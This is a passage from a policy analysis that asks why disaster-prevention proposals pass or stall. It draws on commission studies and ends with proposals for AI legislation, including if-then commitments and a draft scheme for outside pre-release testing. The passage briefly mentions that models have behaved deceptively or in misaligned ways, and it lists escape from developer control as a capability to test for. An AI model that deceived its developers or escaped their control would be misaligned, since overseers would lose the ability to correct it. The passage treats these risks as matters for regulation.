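Proposals reached operation 40 percent of the time whether taxpayers or companies paid first. A low price didn't guarantee success, since Congress set aside $5.6 billion for BioShield while NASA hesitated for years over an asteroid telescope that cost less than a quarter as much. But the coding doesn't measure how heavy a burden each proposal put on companies, and the size of that burden was probably the main difference between SB 1047 and SB 53.

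Industry opposition made no difference to the adoption rate either. Of the three proposals that companies actively supported, only BioShield, which pays the companies, is in operation.

Proposals that followed a recent disaster were adopted at twice the rate of others, but the comparison rests on few cases. The federal AI bills show that attention can achieve little in the short run. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the summer's AI incidents required "a strong response." Thirteen days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations were at a standstill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Senator Amy Klobuchar said the committee wouldn't act before the election.

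The agency result is the clearest, though it could still be luck. If the six successes had been spread at random among the 15 proposals, at least five would have landed in the agency group about 8 percent of the time. With four features tested, the probability that at least one would look this strong by chance could be as high as a third.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A feature is necessary for operation if no proposal becomes operational without it, and sufficient if every proposal with it becomes operational. Fuel is necessary for a car to run but not sufficient, since the battery may be dead.

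None of the four features is necessary or sufficient for success. For each feature, the right-hand column of the counts shows at least one proposal that succeeded without it, and other proposals failed despite having it. A responsible agency comes closest to being necessary, since SB 53 is the only proposal that succeeded without one. An agency combined with a recent disaster comes closest to being sufficient. Of the four proposals with both, all but the 2021 pandemic plan are in operation.

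The coding of SB 53 is also disputed. California's attorney general enforces the law, and the state's emergency services office receives the reports. Both offices existed before the law, but SB 53 is coded as having no existing responsible agency because neither had staff for overseeing AI. Counting the attorney general as a responsible agency would change the result a good deal.

| Coding | Agency present | Agency absent | Probability of a split this strong by chance |
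|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 8% |
| SB 53 counts as having an agency | 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 2% |
| SB 1047 and the RAISE Act count too | 6 of 11 | 0 of 4 | 9% |

Changing one entry makes an agency look necessary and the pattern look much less like luck. But SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also relied on an attorney general, as well as a new body, and treating all three alike removes most of the pattern's apparent strength. Even a perfect record wouldn't prove much with so few cases. If proposals without an agency succeeded a third of the time, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of six in a row failing.

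The counts will also change soon. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the DNA policy should apply in full by October, and NEO Surveyor could launch in September. If all three start on schedule, proposals that followed a recent disaster will no longer have an advantage, because 60 percent of them will be in operation, the same share as for the other proposals. Proposals with an agency would still be in operation more often, at 6 of 8, compared with 3 of 7 for those without one.

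### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied a much larger and better-chosen sample. They picked Washington organizations at random, with the most active lobbyists most likely to be chosen, and asked someone at each one which issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

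After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58, but it had changed significantly on 27 and modestly on 13. On 62 of the 98 issues, people had been lobbying before the study began and continued after its first two years.

The study found only a weak link between attention and change.

| Attention to the issue | Issues | Policy changed within four years |
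|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| High | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Very high | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Baumgartner and his co-authors did not consider this relationship statistically significant, but the percentages point in the same direction as the 15 prevention cases. Attention may be a result as well as a cause, because reporters and politicians follow an issue more closely when they expect something to happen. Three of the four most prominent issues that changed were major presidential initiatives.

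The president mattered far more. The estimated chance that an existing policy would survive two years was 88 percent when the administration stayed neutral or defended it, and 29 percent when the administration pushed for change. Of the 18 issues on which the administration actively defended existing policy, only one saw significant change within two years. But presidential backing was not always enough in the prevention cases, since the White House wrote the 2021 pandemic plan and still didn't get the money.

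Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns, according to a summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where supporters of change had far more resources than their opponents, and on one of the seven where defenders of existing policy had far more.

Other research found that the positions of leading interest groups do affect policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles the two results by suggesting that a few entrenched groups have influence, while the total resources on each side tend to cancel out. If so, the industry column in the table of cases is too crude, because a single word can't show that Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the opposition of nine business groups may have had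 very different weights.

### Commissions that got results

Most detailed plans for preventing disasters come from expert commissions, so the political scientist Jordan Tama's study of 51 national security commissions is a closer comparison. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama 2012) tested whether commissions do better when they follow a crisis, are created by the executive branch, or have a narrow mandate. Tama checked whether the government at least partly adopted each commission's main proposals within two years, and he interviewed 209 people, many of whom rated a commission's impact from one to five.

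Commissions that the executive branch created after a crisis had, on average, about half of their recommendations adopted, compared with 31 percent for commissions without a crisis. These are Tama's figures, as reported in *Recipe for Success* (2025) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Tama also found that unanimous reports and sustained lobbying by commission members helped get recommendations adopted.

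Whether a study counts a proposal as stalled can depend on when the study ends. Early in 2001, the commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama 2011) recounts that the press barely covered the report and the new administration largely ignored it. A study ending in August 2001 would have counted the proposal as completely stalled. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the two chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. The law creating the Department of Homeland Security followed in November 2002.

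Reviewers questioned how Tama measured success. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), Erik Dahl noted that Tama counted a commission as successful if the government adopted its proposals, even if they had no lasting effect. Amy Zegart looked at whether agencies carried out proposals on intelligence and found that commissions had little influence in the 1990s. Tama replied that most commissions have disbanded by the time agencies act, so he couldn't fairly hold them responsible for what agencies did.

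Loch Johnson, who had worked for one of the commissions, doubted the ratings too. Some rested on only two interviews. A terrorism commission scored 3.08, above the median of 2.95, although a year and a half later the government had adopted none of its main proposals.

Tama attributes the success of crisis commissions to their political credibility. But four survey experiments by Miller and Reeves (2017), reported in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, challenge the idea that the public sees presidential commissions as more credible. Governments also choose when to appoint commissions. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that leaders use them to manage blame but hold back when handing authority to experts seems too risky. Leaders may therefore appoint a commission mainly when they can accept its advice,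 which would make commissions look more powerful than they are.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is an important exception to Tama's pattern. Congress created it in the defense act for fiscal year 2019 with a broad mandate, and not in response to any particular crisis. In March 2020 it published 82 recommendations. The government had at least partly carried out 58 percent of them within two years and three-quarters after five years, according to FDD.

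The commission's staff attribute its success to its methods. They turned 54 of the recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft bills. Four sitting members of Congress served on the commission, and one of them chaired a subcommittee that helped write the annual defense act. Officials from federal agencies also served, so the agencies knew in advance what the commission would propose. Nine months after the report, Congress put 22 of the commission's provisions into the defense act. Luck also helped, because the pandemic had disrupted other groups' lobbying just as legislators were looking for proposals.

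FDD houses the commission's successor, so these grades are partly a self-assessment. The 58 percent also includes partial action, while the 31 percent for ordinary commissions counts only full adoption. But the biodefense commission also grades itself, and it marked 3 percent of its items complete after about five years, so differences in grading can't easily explain the gap. Partisanship might explain some of it, since the parties had few fixed positions on cybersecurity in 2020, but the biodefense proposals weren't especially partisan either.

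### An agency, or a way around a vote?

The Solarium record suggests that sponsors and bills matter more than the four features, and the 15 cases partly support this. Four of the six proposals in operation needed no new law. NASA adopted the 1998 goal, and FERC ordered the three grid standards under its existing powers. BioShield and SB 53 each had to pass a legislature as an ordinary bill, although an annual spending act had already provided BioShield's money.

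Whether a proposal needed a new law or a large new appropriation is more strongly associated with adoption than any of the four features. Four of the five proposals that needed neither are in operation, compared with two of the ten that needed one. Moving pulse protection to the first group, because FERC could have ordered it, changes the counts to 4 of 6 and 2 of 9. This feature deserves some suspicion because it was identified only after looking at the results. Still, it plausibly explains why agencies help, since supporters can skip most of the steps at which bills fail when an agency already has the power to act.

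Proposals with a responsible agency also tend to come from older fields. None of the six DNA and AI proposals had one, while all but one of the others did. Their higher adoption rate might therefore be due to the age of the field, since people in older fields have had decades to settle on an approach. The difference also depends heavily on one regulator, FERC. Excluding the three FERC standards, 2 of the 5 remaining proposals with an agency are in operation, compared with 1 of the 7 without one.

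Some of the cases aren't fully independent. NASA is building NEO Surveyor to meet the 2005 mandate, and New York copied most of SB 53. The 15 cases therefore provide less evidence than 15 independent ones would.

### Selection bias

These 15 proposals are not a random sample. All of them became well enough known to leave a detailed record, and several come in pairs that make a useful contrast, such as solar storms and nuclear pulses. Their 40 percent success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often such proposals succeed.

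Studying only well-known cases can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 100 proposals follow a disaster and 30 of them succeed, while another 100 don't follow a disaster and only 10 succeed. People remember every proposal in the first group, but in the second they remember all 10 successes and only 15 of the 90 failures. A researcher who studied the remembered proposals would find a success rate of 30 percent after disasters and 40 percent without them, and would wrongly conclude that disasters make proposals less likely to succeed.

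This bias probably makes attention look less useful than it is, because obscure failures are the easiest cases to miss. It could affect the agency result in either direction. Proposals that an existing agency ignored may leave no trace, which would make having an agency look more useful than it is. Ideas that never reached an agency may also go unrecorded, and missing those would have the opposite effect.

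A better study would start from complete lists of recommendations, such as the biodefense commission's 87 or the EMP Commission's 90 or more, and have coders who didn't know the outcomes judge the features. Even the lobbying study missed issues that no organization was working on. It found that the concerns of the poor were largely absent from the lobbying agenda, according to a review of the book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The people whom prevention would protect are often as unorganized as the poor.

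### When a stall is the right result

A proposal counts as a success here if it is in operation, but some proposals deserve to fail. BioWatch, for example, is in operation but may not work. Caution is more valuable when policy changes are large and rarely reversed, as they were for most of the lobbying issues where policy changed at all.

When officials later adopt a stalled proposal without new reasons, it suggests that stalls do not mainly reflect sound judgment. Cold-weather protection for power plants is a strong example. Federal staff recommended it after the 2011 freeze, but regulators made it binding only after the 2021 storm. Although the second storm was worse, the first had already shown that power plants could freeze.

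The DNA purchasing condition is a less clear case. It took about 20 years, but screening methods improved greatly in that time, so part of the delay may have produced a better rule.

The proposals stalled for different reasons. The CDC argued that handing out medicine kits in advance could do harm, and Newsom argued that SB 1047 was poorly targeted. But the 2021 pandemic plan lost its place in the budget package without anyone having to show that it was a poor use of money.

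## Designing AI proposals to pass and last

Drafters can make an AI law easier to pass by requiring less of companies, but the law will then usually prevent less harm. Many drafting choices involve this kind of trade-off, and a rough formula helps show when it is worth making.

### The value of a proposal

The value of a proposal is the product of three numbers:

value = chance of adoption × cut in risk while in force × chance of lasting

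The table uses made-up numbers to compare a licensing law, under which companies need government approval to release a model, with a disclosure law, under which they publish safety plans and report incidents. The cut in risk is the share of the danger that each law removes while in force.

| | Licensing law | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 10% | 60% |
| Cut in risk while in force | 30% | 5% |
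| Chance of lasting | 50% | 80% |
| Value (share of risk removed) | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The disclosure law has the higher expected value here, although it would reduce risk much less once in force. An adopted licensing law would remove 15 percent of the risk on average (0.30 × 0.50), so it would match the disclosure law at a 16 percent chance of adoption. Above that, the licensing law would be the better one to campaign for. Events like the hacks of summer 2026 could plausibly double a 10 percent chance, so the better choice can change within months.

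The result also depends heavily on how much disclosure reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If disclosure cuts risk by only 2 percent, the ranking flips once the licensing law's chance reaches about 6 percent. If disclosure cuts risk by 10 percent, that threshold rises to 32 percent.

### Who acts and who pays

Past cases favor giving the job to a regulator that already has legal powers, staff and a budget. No US agency has clear authority over the release of AI models, but the Commerce Department comes closest, because it houses the government's AI testing center and controls exports. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

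The government can therefore use an existing power within days, while a new regulator would first have to hire staff. But Bullock notes that Congress did not design export controls for AI models and that the company got no due process, which makes such orders vulnerable in court. Relying on an existing department also means accepting its other goals and its current leaders. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and Bullock writes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

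A proposal should also state who pays, because otherwise its supporters have to settle it later in the appropriations committees. The method of payment matters as much as the amount. Under the Illinois law, AI companies hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. A fee paid to the regulator, which then chooses the auditor, would avoid that. But a stated fee gives companies a figure to attack. Congress would also have to let the regulator spend the money without a yearly vote, which appropriators may resist because it reduces their control.

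### Preparing the text

Supporters who have a text ready before an incident can use the attention the incident brings. The sponsors of the June 2026 draft reused language from several bipartisan bills, including a longstanding one to give the testing center a firm legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But a text written in advance may not cover the next incident, just as a bill about public releases would not have covered the summer's hacks.

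Someone also has to take the text to legislators. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, one writer's series of essays, estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate, and argues that good ideas have almost no chance without people working full time to overcome opposition and inertia. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's success fits this argument, since its members kept promoting the draft bills after they published their report.

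A long bill should contain at least one part that can pass alone. Obernolte and Trahan could quickly turn their June draft into a bill because the part on frontier models didn't depend on the rest. But a bill can lose allies when it is split, because a group that cared mainly about the sections on schools or layoffs has less reason to help once those are gone. Companies may also object least to the part that passes alone.

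The defense authorization act is still the most reliable vehicle for a short provision with few opponents. But members debate such provisions very little, so drafting mistakes can survive. Negotiators can also remove a contested provision in private at the last minute. Since the act only authorizes spending, a program that depends on public money would still need an appropriation.

### Company support without company control

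In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic was acting as the bill's sponsor rather than just a supporter. The episode shows what supporters gain and lose by working closely with a company.

The draft would have required independent evaluators to examine the largest developers and their models. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

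The weak points were in the test itself. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. To block a model, Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

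Hashim also found parts of the draft that improved on the July FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. These are subjects a developer knows well. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

A reasonable division of roles would let companies comment on costs, timing and trade secrets, while the regulator writes the test, picks the tester and sets the passing mark. Companies will sometimes withdraw their support over this. The regulator may also write a worse test at first, because developers understand their models best.

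### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment requires certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability. This capability is called a tripwire. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and suggested six possible tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions would have to wait until it could.

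A rule that requires safeguards only once AI has a dangerous capability can win votes from legislators who disagree about when that will happen. Those who expect the capability next year can support the rule because it will soon require safeguards, and those who think the danger is decades away can support it because they expect companies to pay for little more than testing until then.

The capability is hard to measure. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests just ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions would probably give poor advice, but one that does well may still be unable to help someone do the real work.

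Tests can also mislead in both directions. A model might do better with different instructions or more tools, so testers could miss a real capability. It might also have memorized the answers, so they could see a capability that isn't there. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that a model is getting close to a dangerous capability. A larger buffer makes a dangerous mistake less likely, but it also requires unnecessary safeguards for a larger number of harmless models.

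Voluntary commitments of this kind have a poor record. Anthropic's old policy set safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pausing development (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In 2026, the company dropped the pause commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

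According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued for the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. One original aim, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was to make companies work urgently on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of falling short, but that pressure evidently wasn't enough.

Kaplan's complaint was about acting alone, so it also supports putting the trigger in a law that binds every developer. A law could make the penalty for breaking the commitment a fine instead of embarrassment. But it would not bind developers in China, and it would have to be much more exact than a company's promise.

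*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* shows why exactness matters. It describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to halt AI development if a model seemed deceptive or misaligned. Models have since behaved in these ways, or come close, and companies have carried on. But words like "deceptive" leave room to argue about whether a model has met the condition. A law could reduce that room by specifying the test, who runs it and the passing mark.

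Exact rules go out of date, so the regulator needs the power both to tighten and to loosen them, which the July FRONTIER Act did not give. Bullock warns that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute, so Congress should grant this power explicitly. A regulator friendly to the industry could use the same power to weaken the rules. Congress could make that harder by requiring a longer notice period for changes that weaken a test than for changes that strengthen it.

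### Do modest laws help or hinder stronger ones?

Many supporters of strict AI rules disagree about whether to accept a weak law when they can get one. Some say it builds the knowledge and staff that a stronger law will need, while others say it lets politicians claim they have solved the problem.

Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, argue that modest laws can give legislators evidence for writing later ones. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. A law such as SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce information about risks. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject.

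Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious danger to national security within ten years, the federal government will have to regulate it, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. So he wants a federal program to start early, even if the Commerce Department runs it badly at first. LawAI, the institute that published his essay, also argues that governments should aggressively adopt measures that make AI safer without hindering innovation much.

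Hashim, by contrast, wrote in October that the AI policy window was wide open and that Anthropic's weak bill "could slam it shut". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, added that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Bullock, who shares part of this concern, opposed the June draft because its override of state laws could have locked in a 2026 framework that would become outdated as models advanced.

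The evidence on AI laws so far is mixed. A modest law doesn't always produce much information. Bullock reports that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's governor also used SB 53 to weaken a stricter bill.

On the other hand, two of the sponsors of a modest bill went on to propose a stricter one. Representatives Jacobs and Beyer introduced a bill on transparency about how companies train and test models in March 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). Eight months later they released the outline of the much stricter SAFE AI Act. But sponsoring a bill is different from passing one, so the example can't show whether Congress would lose interest after enacting a modest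 law.

Congress may strengthen a weak first law in stages or leave it in place for decades. It began addressing air pollution in 1955 by funding research, then passed progressively stronger laws until it required binding national standards in 1970. But its 1976 law on toxic chemicals set such a demanding test for bans that a court threw out most of the government's ban on asbestos products in 1991. Congress didn't overhaul that law until 2016.

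The grid cases suggest one reason for the difference. The guideline that followed the 2011 Texas freeze was voluntary, so FERC could not enforce it, and power plants froze again ten years later. FERC's first solar-storm planning standard was arguably weak too, but it was binding, and FERC twice ordered NERC to strengthen it without going to Congress. A modest AI law is therefore a safer choice if a regulator can tighten it and states can still pass stronger laws, neither of which Anthropic's draft allowed.

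The earlier illustrative numbers can also help determine when safety groups should refuse a modest law. Suppose the disclosure law is certain to pass if the groups accept it. It would then remove 4 percent of the risk (0.05 × 0.80), compared with 15 percent for an adopted licensing law. If accepting it ended any chance of licensing, the groups should refuse only if licensing would otherwise have more than a 27 percent chance of passing (4 ÷ 15). If accepting it halved that chance, the threshold would be 53 percent. A disclosure law that made licensing more likely would always be worth accepting.

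### How AI differs from the older fields

FERC's method of letting the industry draft the rules is a weaker guide for AI than the rest of FERC's record, because AI companies create the hazard the rules are meant to control. Power companies don't cause solar storms, and they lose money in a blackout, so they have some reason to write a useful standard. An AI company can profit from releasing a model even if other people bear most of the risk. The asteroid case is also less relevant, because its supporters mainly needed money, while AI rules mainly require authority over companies.

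AI companies also have far more to spend on politics than DNA suppliers. Hashim and colleagues cite a forecast in a Transformer investigation that AI campaign spending in 2028 will far exceed that of the 2026 midterms. This weakens the reassuring finding that resources explain little about who wins in Washington. Rich lobbies often face rich opponents, but groups that want AI safety rules may not be able to match the whole industry's spending if it unites against a bill.

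So far the AI industry hasn't united against mandatory rules. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on models' capabilities, with evaluations that a model would have to pass before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Days later it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for such audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Supporters of AI rules can therefore expect more help from companies than campaigners for SB 1047 got, but the DNA case suggests that public support from companies may not be enough.

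The pace of AI development weakens two other lessons. FERC needed almost seven years to get from its first order to the solar-storm planning standard now in force, a tolerable delay for a hazard that barely changes. In AI, some hypothetical risks had become documented incidents within a year of SB 53's passage, as Singer and colleagues point out. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait for most of SAFE's measures its biggest problem. Durability also matters less when the hazard changes. A 20-year-old computing threshold could still be in force and cover nothing dangerous, so the "chance of lasting" in the formula should mean the chance that a law keeps working.

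Opponents of AI rules can also argue that limits would help China. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has focused on winning the AI race and removing regulation that might slow American companies. In the older fields, fear of a rival usually helped preventive measures, as it did when the biotechnology commission got its provisions into law. For AI, a national security argument can support either side, and the June order against Fable 5 shows that the same administration will restrict a model when it sees a security risk. A proposal with a fixed maximum delay is easier to defend because its supporters can state the most time American companies could lose.

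### An improved proposal for outside testing

Outside testing before release is a good proposal to redesign because companies, legislators and the White House all support some version of it. Outside testers have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and may notice different problems, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The center also warns that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

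Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But the agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

An improved version could read as follows, with illustrative time limits and fines:

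1. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must submit it to the Commerce Department's AI testing center.
2. The center assigns a licensed outside tester, who completes a screening test within 15 days. If the model falls clearly short of every listed capability, the developer may release it.
3. If the model comes close to a listed capability, the tester has 45 more days to examine it and its safeguards. The developer may not release it until the center finds the safeguards adequate. The center must decide within 60 days of submission, and the developer may ask a court to enforce that deadline.
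4. The first list covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and escape from the developer's control. The center may change the list, the tests and the computing threshold after publishing its reasons. It must give 30 days' notice to tighten a rule and 180 days' notice to loosen one.
5. The duty for each capability begins when the center publishes a test for it. The first test is due 90 days after enactment.
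6. Developers pay fees in proportion to their spending on AI. The center may spend the fees on testers and staff without a yearly appropriation.
7. A developer that releases a model without clearance pays up to $1 million a day, and the center may order the model's withdrawal.
8. States may set stricter rules.
9. In a separate title, the same tests apply before a developer uses a model widely inside the company.

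The fifth clause addresses the Institute for Security and Technology's criticism that OpenAI's blueprint is a sequence of steps "with unstated prerequisites". Starting with existing tests would get the program running, but capabilities without a test would stay uncovered for a while. The seventh clause gives the center a clear way to act on a bad result, which Bullock found missing from the auditing section of the June draft.

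The fees would be small. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the testing center, so ten developers sharing that sum equally would each pay $10 million. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, that is about 0.3 percent of its yearly AI spending. The delay of up to 60 days for the most capable models would burden companies more, and some that now support audits may oppose the proposal because of it.

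The proposal falls short of one of the design choices because the testing center has no power over releases, and only Congress can change that. A president could start sooner by limiting federal agencies to buying models that had passed the tests, much as the new DNA policy controls what federally funded laboratories buy. That rule would cover fewer models, and the next president could end it.

The ninth clause is separate so that Congress can drop it without losing the rest. But dropping it would leave a large gap, because a model can do harm before its release. Testing can also be dangerous, as the summer's hacks showed, so the center's first rule should require testers to use computers with no connection to outside networks.
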